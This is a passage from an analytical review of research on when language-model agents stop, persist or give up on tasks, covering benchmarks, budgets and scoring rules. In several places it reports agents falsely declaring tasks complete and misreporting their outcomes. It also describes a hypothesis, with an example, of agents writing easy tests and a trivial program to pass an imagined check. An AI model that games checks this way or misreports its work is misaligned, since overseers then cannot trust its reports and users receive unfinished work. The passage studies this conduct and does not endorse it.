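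The agents' estimates of their own chances do not fully explain why they kept going. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance of success if it continued, which might account for its behaviour. But Qwen2.5-7B usually kept searching even though it overestimated its chance of success if it answered at once. Its estimates favoured answering at 2,443 decision points, but it answered at only 267 of them.

These estimates are hard to interpret, however. An agent that keeps searching can still answer later, so continuing should give it at least as good a chance as answering now, unless it expects to run out of actions or be misled by what it finds. In their question, the researchers said only that the agent had "an unspecified number of tool interactions left".

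### When the agent knows the scoring

The standard instructions told the agent to answer questions by interacting with a knowledge base. They did not mention the eight-action limit or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so an agent could reasonably have concluded that it should not guess and that it could search for as long as it liked. Claude Haiku 4.5's unanswered questions were counted as failures under a rule it had not been told about.

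Zhang and colleagues therefore tried other instructions. In one version, they told the models the limit, showed a countdown, warned that unanswered questions counted as wrong and allowed answers from memory. In another, they added a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 for each search or lookup. They also tested a rule to stop and answer after five useless results in a row. One version included this rule in the instructions, and another enforced it in software. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, averaged over the six patterns.

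| Model | Standard instructions | Budget stated | Budget and price stated | Stopping rule stated | Stopping rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 20.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 26.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 46.4 | 45.8 | 43.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 57.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (200 questions) | 51.8 | not tested | 66.3 | 56.1 | 61.1 |

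Stating the budget helped all four open models, and for three of them it worked about as well as enforcing the rule. But when the tool failed throughout, the three smallest models gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action allowed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models stopped because of the deadline rather than the evidence.

That conclusion is right, but waiting for the deadline is also optimal when searches carry no penalty. Answering from memory is like the fallback in the earlier deadline example, except that it takes only one step, so the agent can search until it has one action left and then answer. An agent that does this has a same-step contrast of zero and no regret.

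When the budget doubled from 8 actions to 16, the three smallest models typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. On a tool that failed throughout, Qwen3-8B's average number of calls rose from 5.8 to 12.0, while its success rate fell from 20% to 18%. Qwen3-32B's typical answer moved only from the sixth action to the seventh, and under the enforced rule, most models still typically answered on the sixth. Doubling the budget is a good way to find out what makes an agent stop, but it does not show that the agent stops at the wrong time, because the optimal quitting point also moves.

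When each call loses 0.05 points, searching once more before answering is worthwhile only if the search raises the chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points. Yet when the tool failed throughout, the three smallest models still gave 53–86% of their answers on the last action. Using all seven calls loses 0.35 points, so even an agent that was then right 20% of the time would lose 0.15 points per question on average. The agents could not have known at the start that the tool would never recover, but they knew the payoffs and could have skipped the last few calls, so making those calls was over-persistence.

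Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted differently to the same instructions. It answered 98.5% of questions when the tool failed throughout, and it succeeded more often overall than with the enforced rule. The researchers introduced the limit, the permission to guess, the penalty for not answering and the price all at once, and also fixed some formatting problems that had affected its earlier runs, so it is unclear which changes helped. Still, the improvement suggests that Claude Haiku 4.5 had left so many questions unanswered largely because it did not know the scoring.

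### Stating the rule and enforcing it

When Zhang and colleagues wrote the five-result rule into the instructions, Llama-3.1-8B (contrast +0.09) and Qwen3-32B (+0.08) were the only open models that followed it, and they did so only partly. Claude Haiku 4.5 also followed it partly and answered 56.5% of questions with the broken tool. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of their judgments. Telling the three smallest models how many useless results they had seen in a row did not produce a positive contrast either.

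The software enforced the rule by counting the agent's useless judgments and, after the fifth, allowing it only to answer. Contrasts rose to between +0.33 and +0.40. The simulated agent with a threshold of five had scored +0.38, so these values mainly confirm that the software worked.

Success is a more informative measure, and the enforced rule raised it by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of this gain came just from making the agents answer. In a control, the software acted on random "useless" signals that were about as frequent as the model's own. The control produced about three quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, just over half for Llama-3.1-8B and a fifth for Qwen3-8B. The rest came from acting on the model's own judgments.

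Letting a model reason at length before each action did not make its stopping depend on the evidence either. When the tool was broken, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions with long reasoning and 11% without it. But when the tool was set to recover after two failures, the model with long reasoning answered 47% of questions before seeing a genuine result.

### Is five the right number?

Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of five because it gave the highest success on 100 practice questions, where searches carried no penalty; they did not derive it as an optimum. How well the threshold works depends on how soon the tool recovers. When the tool recovered only after five failures, the enforced rule made agents quit just before the tool started working, and Qwen3-8B's success fell from 41% to 20%.

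Someone who knew the six patterns, and could tell an unrelated paragraph from one that was merely unhelpful, would use the results to decide when to stop, rather than counting to five. If the first three results are unrelated, the tool is equally likely to work on the next search or to stay broken. If the fourth is also unrelated, the tool will stay broken, so she should answer if calls have a price. But if the first two results are genuine and the third is unrelated, she knows that the tool will not recover, because the only pattern that begins that way has no recovery.

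At the third result, she might answer after two useful results but keep searching after three useless ones, which would make her same-step contrast negative. The agents did not know the patterns, so counting useless results in a row was a reasonable policy for them. But in this test, the sign of the contrast does not prove whether an agent stopped at the right time.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the three smallest models had stopped earlier, by going back to points in the unaided runs and making the model answer there. Answering at the first point where a model had judged five results in a row useless succeeded 15–17% of the time. In the original runs, the models went on to make about 2.5 more calls and succeeded only 0.5–6.5% of the time.

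This shows that the agents used their remaining actions poorly, not that the fifth useless result was the optimal quit point. The continuation value assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards, but these agents mostly never answered. An agent that searched twice more and then answered might have done just as well as one that answered at once. If so, the loss came entirely from never answering.

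A second analysis is closer to a normative baseline. Zhang and colleagues used the same replays to score every policy of answering after a fixed number of results, after a fixed number of useless results in a row, or at whichever comes first. The table compares the best of these policies with the agents' scores, in points per question, with 1 point for a correct answer.

| Model | Price per call | Best simple policy | Shortfall with standard instructions | Shortfall with budget stated | Shortfall with rule enforced |
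|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 7 useless in a row | 0.057 | −0.039 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 useless in a row or 5 results | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 7 results | 0.071 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.05 | 3 results | 0.140 | 0.092 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 3 useless in a row or 4 results | 0.277 | 0.173 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 3 useless in a row or 5 results | 0.180 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

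If calls carry no penalty, two of the three models should wait for the seventh result, which leaves one action for the answer. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, all three should stop much sooner, and waiting for five useless results in a row is too long. So the five-result rule is a reasonable compromise, but it is not a standard for judging whether a single run is too long or too short.

The best simple policy is not a true optimum either. The researchers considered only policies that count results, and they picked the best one using the same runs on which they scored it. Qwen2.5-7B earned more than this policy when told the budget, so its shortfall was negative. The shortfalls therefore show roughly how much a better stopping rule could have gained, but they don't measure regret exactly.

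### When there is a better tool to use

Agents made their clearest mistakes in a version with a second search tool that never failed. The instructions described this tool as slower and more expensive, and recommended it if the main tool did not give useful results. Each search with a broken main tool now used up an action that the agent could have used on the second tool.

When the main tool failed throughout, Llama-3.1-8B switched to the backup by its fourth action on only 17% of questions. Its accuracy was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. Disabling the main tool after five useless results raised accuracy to 22%. Qwen3-32B switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions, usually after the first useless result, and answered 60% correctly.

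Qwen3-32B's contrast for leaving the main tool was only +0.02 because the model rarely waited for a second useless result before leaving, which was sensible when a good alternative was available. A test that measured only gradual responses to evidence would not have shown the difference between this model and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Tests with stated odds

An experimenter can judge more precisely whether an agent stopped at the right time if the agent knows every payoff and probability. Zhang and Zhao gave language models the crystal game, in which a player spends some of ten steps improving a crystal and then collects its value. The models' figures in the table are their most common choices, and the percentages are the expected loss from each choice, calculated from the game's rules.

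| Chance that a fusion works | Value after a success | Best number of fusions | GPT-4-turbo | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 times | 9 | 5 (loses 89%) | 5 (loses 89%) |
| 0.8 | 1.5 times | 7 | 5 (loses 15%) | 6 (loses 5%) |
| 0.2 | 3 times | 7 | 6 (loses 5%) | 2 (loses 50%) |
| 0.2 | 1.5 times | 0 | 5 (loses 19%) | 3 (loses 7%) |

Both models quit too early in three versions and too late in the fourth, as many people did. GPT-4-turbo chose five or six fusions in every version, so it may have preferred the middle of the round and largely ignored the odds. The models came much closer to the optimum when the researchers gave them the formula and a worked example and had them explain why the example was optimal, but this mostly tested whether they could follow a method. Both are 2024 models, and each played only a few rounds.

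Other games resemble stopping tests, but the studies using them do not compare models with an optimum. In the balloon task, each pump adds money, and the player loses it all if the balloon bursts. *CogBench* (2024) used balloons with initial bursting chances of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/128 that rose with each pump. If every bursting point up to the 8th, 32nd or 128th pump is equally likely, a player who knows this should stop after 4, 16 or 64 pumps, but *CogBench* used the task to measure risk-taking. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) told models the reward per pump but not the chances of bursting, so no single number of pumps is correct in its version.

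Hugging Face's *Can LLMs play the game of science* has models work out a secret card rule in at most 30 turns. An early correct guess earns more, and a wrong guess loses 2 points. If waiting a turn loses 1 point and the next card would reveal the rule, a model should guess now only if it is at least two-thirds sure. Guessing at the right time therefore depends on how accurately the model judges its own confidence.

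Good decisions in other gambling tasks are not evidence that a model stops when it should. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* that most of the five models they tested outperformed people at choosing cards and placing bets, but none of their three tasks involved deciding when to quit.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) comes closest to an exact test. A prize worth 1 is in one of three boxes. The agent can guess a box at once or check one first, but each check multiplies the final prize by a stated factor, such as 0.5. According to the researchers, the optimal policy is to guess the most likely box if its probability exceeds this factor, and otherwise to check that box.

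As stated, this rule sometimes requires a check when guessing at once would earn more on average. Suppose the boxes have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the factor is 0.5. Guessing at once earns 0.4 on average. The rule requires checking the first box, which earns an average of only 0.35, made up of 0.5 × 0.4 from cases where the prize is there and 0.6 × 0.25 from cases where it is not. If the researchers scored the model by this rule as written, some of the choices they counted as mistakes may have been improvements.

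Comparing the model with the rule still shows how much its information and reasoning matter. Qwen3-8B followed the rule in 94 of 100 games when it knew the chances and could reason before acting, and it earned 0.625 on average, compared with 0.649 for the rule. It followed the rule in only 20 games when it knew the chances but could not reason first, and in 23 when it could reason but did not know the chances. No agent could have calculated the rule without the chances, so the last figure is not a fair measure of the model's decisions.

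Ding and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to look up a document before answering a factual question. Looking it up multiplied the reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The model was right 23% of the time without a document and 58% of the time with one, so for a typical question, looking it up raised the expected reward only if the factor was above about 0.39. Without reasoning first, the model looked up a document for almost every question. With reasoning, it did so for 61% of questions, but its choices depended only weakly on the factor. When the researchers gave it an accurate estimate of its chance of being right without the document, its choices depended much more strongly on the factor, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

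In a third task, the model had to read a data file in an unknown format. It could test its assumptions about the format first or run its code immediately. Each choice carried a penalty, and the relative size of the two penalties varied. Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model on the reward after these penalties. Training raised its reward, but the trained model always ran a test first, even when running the code immediately carried the smaller penalty.

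## How often do language-model agents stop early on long tasks?

The agents with the failing search tool had eight actions per question, and most of them kept searching until the end. In other tests, tasks take hundreds or thousands of actions, and some models stop with most of their budget unused. Here, an agent "stops early" if it ends its run with work unfinished and budget left, whether or not this reduces its reward.

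### Four ways to end a run

A failed run can end when the agent reports that the task is done (a declared completion), admits that it is giving up, or runs out of budget. It can also end because the software around the agent fails, for example when the connection to the model breaks.

An agent decides to stop only when it declares the task complete or admits giving up, and these suggest different problems. An agent that wrongly reports success may have misjudged its progress, while one that admits giving up has reported that work remains. If an agent runs out of budget, we don't know when it would have stopped on its own, as with the rats that were still responding when their session ended. A software failure also doesn't show whether the agent would have continued.

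### Business tasks with an allowance of tool calls

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks in seven fields, including finance, logistics and equipment maintenance. Each task has many smaller goals, such as repairing a device or completing a booking, and later work often depends on earlier results. To succeed, an agent must meet every goal and some requirements for the whole task.

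A rule-based program first completed every task, which proved that the task was possible. The researchers counted the tokens in the program's tool calls and in the replies, and used this workload to sort the tasks into five bands of 210. The smallest band goes up to about 64,000 tokens (64K) and the largest up to about a million (1M). The program's run also determined how many tool calls an agent could make:

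allowance = all of the program's calls + half of its calls that carried out business operations.

If the program made 1,000 calls, 600 of which carried out business operations, an agent was allowed 1,300, leaving 300 extra for mistakes. Agents that succeeded typically made about 10% more calls than the program, so the allowance was usually large enough for a competent agent.

The average share of goals the agents met fell from 90.4% in the smallest band to 46.8% in the largest. Liu and colleagues then looked at runs in which the agent submitted a final answer and failed, and counted those in which it had met under 25% of its goals and still had over 50% of its allowance. The table includes nearly all the failed answers, leaving out only those missing either measurement.

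| Workload | Failed final answers | Little done, much allowance left | Share of failed final answers | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 206 | 5 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 128K | 406 | 21 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 256K | 518 | 79 | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 512K | 609 | 191 | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 1M | 706 | 381 | 54.0% | 36.3% |

The cut-offs of 25% and 50% are arbitrary, but the trend does not depend on the 50% cut-off. The share in the largest band is 58.9% with a cut-off of 40% of the allowance and 47.5% with a cut-off of 60%, while the share in the smallest band remains 2.4% with either. Stops with more than half the allowance left are also early by the program's standard. The allowance is at most one and a half times the number of calls the program needed, so these agents had made less than three-quarters of that number.

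The models differed a lot. In the largest band, 83.0% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's measured failed answers met both conditions, and its median failed answer had 1.2% of the goals met and 96.1% of the allowance left. The share was 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 41% for the other three models combined (Grok 4.6, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), which also failed less often. Grok 4.6 succeeded on 52.4% of the largest tasks. In one successful run, it completed all 256 bookings after 3,571 attempted calls, 170 of which produced errors.

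### What the agents knew when they stopped

The researchers told the agents their allowance in the instructions. After an agent submitted a final answer, it received a message asking whether it was sure it wanted to end the entire task and explaining how to continue instead. The run ended only if the agent submitted a final answer again, so these stops were unlikely to be accidental.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to review and publish 81 pages of documents. It submitted a final answer after completing 11 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls, then confirmed the answer without doing any more work. At the same pace, all 81 pages would have taken about 1,270 calls, which was within its limit. The conversation was also still too short for the software to have replaced any of it with a summary, so the agent had not lost any earlier notes that way.

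The figures do not show whether the agents thought they had finished. The agents used the same action to end a task "whether complete or incomplete", and their instructions asked them to state what remained and, if the task was incomplete, why they were stopping. Liu and colleagues did not report how many agents claimed to have finished, so the 54.0% combines declared completions with admissions of giving up, in unknown proportions. Someone could separate the two by reading the final messages.

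The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect the outcome. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 50 of the finance tasks again in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents. It succeeded on 42 of them, compared with 9 in the main test, and its failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. Codex changed the tool interface, the connection to the model and the handling of long conversations all at once, so any of these could be responsible. Even on the largest finance tasks in the main test, the model met 85.8% of its goals on average, so Codex helped it deliver work that was already nearly finished. The comparison doesn't show whether Codex would have prevented the much earlier stops in other fields, where the model had done little of the work.

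### What longer runs achieved

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the agents gained from the extra calls in their allowance. They scored 3,374 runs twice, once when the agent had made as many calls as the program and again at the full allowance. In each run, some piece of work had failed a check by the first scoring. The average share of goals met rose from 61.0% to 88.6% in the smallest band, but only from 51.2% to 56.9% in the largest.

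The average gain of 5.7 percentage points in the largest band does not show that agents on those tasks had little to gain by continuing, because the 3,374 runs were not a sample of runs that stopped early and then resumed. If an agent had already stopped, the researchers used its last result for both scores, so its gain was zero. If half of the runs in the largest band had ended before the first point, for example, the agents that carried on would have gained an average of 11.4 percentage points. Some of the difference between the bands may therefore be a result of early stopping rather than a reason for it. Even a corrected figure would describe only the agents that chose to continue, which may have had better prospects than those that stopped.

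In the same data, agents usually tried again when a goal on one of the largest tasks failed a check. On average, they eventually met 74.1% of such goals, rechecked another 15.8% without success and never rechecked the remaining 10.1%. A count of retries would still be a misleading measure of persistence here, because agents can keep retrying the part of a job they are working on and leave the rest unfinished. Many runs in the same size band ended with most of the work undone.

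### Terminal tasks with a time limit

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, found a very different pattern. They gave 17 models 46 tasks to do in a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer. The tasks included repairing a climate-data program and rewriting three software libraries. Agents could earn partial credit, scored from 0 to 1, and needed at least 0.95 to pass. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks, and the average was 6.4%.

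Each run had a limit of 90 minutes. The paper reports that of 660 unresolved runs, 518 (79%) reached the limit with the agent still working. The agent stopped by itself in another 124, and software errors ended the other 18. However, 17 models on 46 tasks make 782 runs, and only 50 passed, so there should be 732 unresolved runs. The paper does not account for the missing 72. Even if the agents had stopped by themselves in all of those, timeouts would still make up 71% of unresolved runs.

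The next table puts all the failed runs from both studies on the same footing.

| How the failed run ended | Business tasks | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ended it | 2,558 (90.5%) | 124 (18.8%) |
| The budget ran out | 169 (6.0%) | 518 (78.5%) |
| Other causes | 99 (3.5%) | 18 (2.7%) |

The 54.0% and 79% figures are shares of different things, so they do not conflict. The 54.0% figure excludes successful runs and runs that exhausted their allowance. The runs it counts make up about 47% of all failed runs in the largest band and 36.3% of all runs. A single benchmark could produce both figures. For example, if 79 of 100 failed runs timed out, 20 ended with a final answer, and 11 of those 20 answers came after little progress, the timeout rate would be 79% and the share of low-progress answers would be 55%.

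But the table uses the same denominator for both studies, and their results still differ. The budgets probably explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues gave larger tasks larger allowances. Li and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for every task and, while designing the tasks, adjusted the difficulty until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro under the same limit. This would naturally produce a high rate of timeouts. An agent that would give up after two hours is counted as a timeout under a 90-minute limit but as an early stop under a three-hour limit.

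The type of budget also matters. Long reasoning and slow connections use up clock time but not tool calls, so a slow model may reach a time limit before it would have stopped by itself. The limit may also have affected models differently, since one of them, Hy3, averaged 176 minutes per task. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Li and colleagues do not state whether the agents had information about their time limit. Without it, the agents could not plan around the limit.

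Most runs that timed out were far from passing, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Some of the agents that stopped by themselves had come much closer. Li and colleagues describe 14 runs as "false finishes" because the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark. Seven of these were on the same task, a set of legal cases in 70 stages. Seven different models stopped there with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes remaining. That task may have a misleading finishing point, so the 14 runs are weaker evidence of a general habit of stopping early than they seem.

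In the other 110 runs that an agent ended by itself, it scored below 0.75. Kimi K2.6's early exits averaged 0.11. Li and colleagues say that early exits often indicate overconfidence, but an agent that stops at 0.11 may have known that it was giving up. As in the business tasks, the published counts do not separate overconfidence from knowingly giving up.

### Two research projects with budget to spare

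Agents may also stop early on work that has no fixed end. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

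The two agents could check their remaining budgets at any time, and the researchers had encouraged them to use what was left. One spent only a little over a third of its $3,000, and the other spent about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Whether this counts as stopping early depends on whether the budget is measured in time or money. The agent stopped with seven hours of its six days left, or about 5%, but had spent less than half its money. The agents' reports also do not fit neatly under declared completion or giving up. At the original deadline, which the researchers then extended by a day, the agents submitted drafts with completion reports in which they rated the papers "Weak Reject" and listed what they would do with more time. They presented the projects as complete while admitting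 that the papers were not good enough. They also could not give up by submitting nothing, because they did not have that option.

A more important stop may have come much earlier. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, often after small tests, and then worked for days on what remained. Total working time therefore wouldn't show when they gave up on the harder question.

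Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents stop early because they have a poor sense of how much they can do in a given time. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it learned from text written by people, who can't work that fast. The researchers did not test this explanation, and two projects with one model can't show how often agents stop early.

In a repeat of one of the projects, GPT-5.6 Sol used its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The software restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining, so the run could end only when one of the budgets ran out. Spending the full $3,000 is therefore little evidence of when this model would have stopped by itself.

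Published scores can hide the same kind of help. Kirgis and colleagues point to PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents have a fixed time to improve small language models. According to a note on its leaderboard, someone manually told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Restarting an agent is a reasonable way to find out what it can do, but researchers studying stopping have to record each stop before they restart the agent.

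### Finishing a task and reporting it correctly

An agent can also finish a task without detecting that it has. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,000 short tasks in simulated homes, such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The agents saw only what was in front of them and were not told whether their actions had worked. They had 5 to 40 steps, depending on the task, and had to end each run by reporting its outcome.

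The researchers gave each model two scores:

- **World completion:** the share of runs in which the goal was true at the end.
- **Benchmark success:** the share in which the goal was true and the agent had also reported it correctly.

The gap between them is the share of runs in which the agent achieved the goal but did not report it correctly. The table shows four of the 20 models.

| Model | World completion | Benchmark success | Gap in percentage points |
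|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal about equally often, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 was more than twice as likely to both achieve it and report it correctly. InternVL3.5-38B often ran out of steps without making a report. When it did so after achieving the goal, the extra steps gained nothing. A benchmark that scored only the final state of the home would have given the two models about the same score.

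A model with a small gap can still give unreliable reports. If an agent claims success without achieving the goal, both of its scores for that run are zero and the gap does not change. This error matters most for early stopping, and Chen and colleagues count it separately as a false report. GPT-5.4 has a small gap, but false reports were common among its failures.

Telling agents whether each action worked helped most models complete more tasks. It improved final reports only for models whose reports already tended to match the state of the home. Judging that a task is finished therefore seems partly separate from being able to do it. But these tasks were short and required agents to interpret images, so the size of the gap may not carry over to long text tasks.

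The method would carry over easily. For each long run, an experimenter could record whether the agent claimed to have finished and whether it had. In the business tasks, this would separate agents that stopped early but claimed to be done from those that stopped early without claiming so.

### Are models aiming at a check they imagine?

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu, who trains and evaluates coding agents, offers one explanation for false claims of completion. Fu describes agents that reason about which tests an evaluator will probably run, write a few easy tests of their own, and declare the task done as soon as those pass. In an example Fu takes from Google DeepMind, an agent first tests only that a program returns an empty list when given one, then writes a program that always returns an empty list.

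Fu distinguishes this from cheating because the agent does not tamper with the real tests or exploit a flaw in them. It predicts how thorough the final check will be and does just enough to pass. In a stopping problem, this agent assigns no value to continuing because it predicts that its work so far is enough to earn the reward.

This is a plausible hypothesis, but Fu reports no measurements from these training runs. The evidence from the long tasks is mixed. In the terminal tasks, the visible checks covered only simple cases, and hidden tests determined most of the score. An agent that stopped once the visible checks passed would have produced the kind of false finish that Li and colleagues found, but so would an agent that honestly thought its work was complete.

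The research projects are harder to explain in this way, because the agents had their own reviewer, which rejected every draft, and they still stopped with money left. However, they gave too much weight to the most lenient of several outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Many of Gemini 3.8 Flash's stops do not fit the hypothesis well either, because an agent that stops after meeting about 1% of its goals would have to expect an extremely shallow check.

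An experimenter could test the hypothesis by giving three groups of agents the same task and budget but different information about the final check. The first group would be told that the check covers a few simple cases, the second that it covers every requirement, and the third would be told nothing about it. Any agent trying to pass should work longer when it expects a thorough check, so a difference between the first two groups would not be enough to support the hypothesis. The hypothesis also predicts that the third group will stop at about the same point as the first.

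## When is stopping early on a long task a mistake?

An agent that stops with work unfinished and budget left has made a mistake only if the further work would have been worth more than the resources it used. In games with buttons or crystals, the experimenter can calculate this because she knows the odds. But nobody knows the odds that an agent that has published 11 of 81 pages will manage the other 70. In such cases, the experimenter can return a software agent, unlike a rat or a person, to the moment it stopped and see what happens if it carries on.

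### Running the agent on from where it stopped

The procedure has four steps:

1. Let the agent work under its normal instructions. When it ends its run, save its files and its conversation, and score the work as it stands.
2. Restore the saved state several times. Each time, make the agent continue for a set number of steps, and score the result.
3. Average these scores and subtract the price of the extra steps.
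4. Compare the result with the score at the stop. If continuing comes out ahead, the agent stopped too early.

Suppose an agent stops with 40% of its goals met, for a score of 0.40. The experimenter restores the state 20 times and makes the agent use 50 more tool calls each time. Four of these continuations finish the whole task and score 1.00, fourteen reach 0.50, and two ruin the earlier work and score zero, for an average of 0.55. If each extra call lowers the score by 0.002, the average drops by 0.10 to 0.45, so stopping lost 0.05. If each lowers it by 0.004, the average drops to 0.35, and the agent was right to stop.

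The break-even price is the price at which stopping and continuing are equally good:

break-even price = (average score after continuing − score at the stop) ÷ extra calls = 0.15 ÷ 50 = 0.003 per call.

An experimenter can report this figure even if the benchmark doesn't set a price per call, and readers can compare it with their own costs. If a reader values the finished task at $10 and pays 2 cents per call, each call costs 0.002 of the task's value, so the agent should have continued. At 5 cents per call, that fraction rises to 0.005, and the agent was right to stop.

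Early calls may only prepare for later gains, so it is best to try continuations of several lengths. The break-even price is then the highest average gain per call among those lengths.

The experimenter should also score the work at intervals during each continuation, because an agent free to stop could do so partway through. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this option in models that can abandon a chain of reasoning and pass the question to a fallback, such as a human expert. Under their rule, the model gives up when its chance of reaching the right answer falls below the value of the fallback. Suppose that chance is 0.5, a right answer is worth 1, the fallback is worth 0.55, and the next few lines will show whether the approach works. Under the rule, the model gives up now and scores 0.55. A model that read on and gave up only if the approach failed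 would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.78, on average. Davidov and colleagues recognize this "option value of waiting" and show when it disappears, for example when a poor line of reasoning cannot recover.

Restoring an agent properly takes care. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains coding agents by branching from saved points, stores the files with the matching conversation and bans background processes, so that everything the agent needs is on the disk. *SecondChance* (2026) checks each restored state before the model acts, but warns that a replay can still diverge, for example if a command depends on the network.

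The model that stopped should be the one that continues the task. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) defines continuation value as a particular solver's average success from a particular state. If a stronger model finished the task, that would show it was still possible, but the agent that stopped might have had little chance of finishing it. Using the same model provides a capability-conditioned baseline, though a modest one. The result reflects what the model actually does with the extra calls, some of which it may waste, whereas the optimal quit point depends on the best use it could make of them.

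### What the score rewards

The same 20 continuations give different answers under different scoring rules. The table assumes that every continuation uses all 50 calls.

| Scoring rule | Stop now | Average after 50 more calls | Break-even price per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for the final state | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.0030 |
| Partial credit for the best state reached | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.0038 |
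| Credit only for a finished task | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0040 |
| Partial credit, minus 0.30 for a false claim to have finished, if the agent always claims it | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.0042 |
| Partial credit, minus 2 for each continuation that ruins earlier work | 0.40 | 0.35 | none |

Under all-or-nothing credit, an agent that stops at 0.40 earns nothing, so it loses no credit by continuing. But further progress also earns nothing unless the agent finishes. If the four successful continuations had stalled at 0.90, the break-even price would have dropped to zero, even though the agent would have more than doubled its completed work in those runs.

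If unused budget earns nothing and continuing cannot lower the score, stopping early is never better than continuing. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), one agent handed in a partial file with 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left, for no apparent gain. But a larger budget does not guarantee better work. When agents could overrun the budget, some improved substantially, but 47 of the 60 runs still did worse than the same model answering directly, compared with 48 before.

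The second row of the table applies if the evaluator keeps the best version of the work. Usually only the final version counts, and an agent that keeps working can damage something it has already finished. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured this in *Termination Lag* by testing every version of the code that agents produced while repairing software. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct repair, the agent later broke it and handed in a wrong one.

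An agent that suspects it has finished has to weigh the risk of leaving a wrong repair in place against the risk of breaking a correct one. Suppose further work has a 20% chance of fixing a wrong repair and a 5% chance of breaking a correct one. Even if extra steps carry no penalty, the agent should stop once it is more than 80% sure that its repair is correct.

A penalty for false claims makes continuing more attractive only if the agent can't stop honestly. If it can report that the work is unfinished, stopping is worth 0.40 again and the break-even price returns to 0.003. An experimenter can then separate the error of stopping early from the error of falsely claiming to have finished. At a price of 0.002, an agent that stops at 0.40 and claims to have finished loses 0.05 by stopping and another 0.30 by making the claim.

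Benchmarks differ in how they score an early stop. In *Async-RBench* (2026), an agent that finishes before certain events reach it gets zero for those events in one score, but it can still pass the task. In *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution Cycles* (2026), an agent that reaches the goal can still fail because it did not stop. An experimenter who reports that agents stop too early needs to say which score she means.

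### When quitting prevents harm

The last row of the table covers tasks in which carrying on can hurt someone. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested quitting in such tasks with ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate banking, medical and home-security software. Its 144 scenarios contain requests that leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to let Alice Smith in for a delivery without saying which Alice Smith.

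The researchers gave 12 models three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed it, and the third required the model to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information. Another language model then rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

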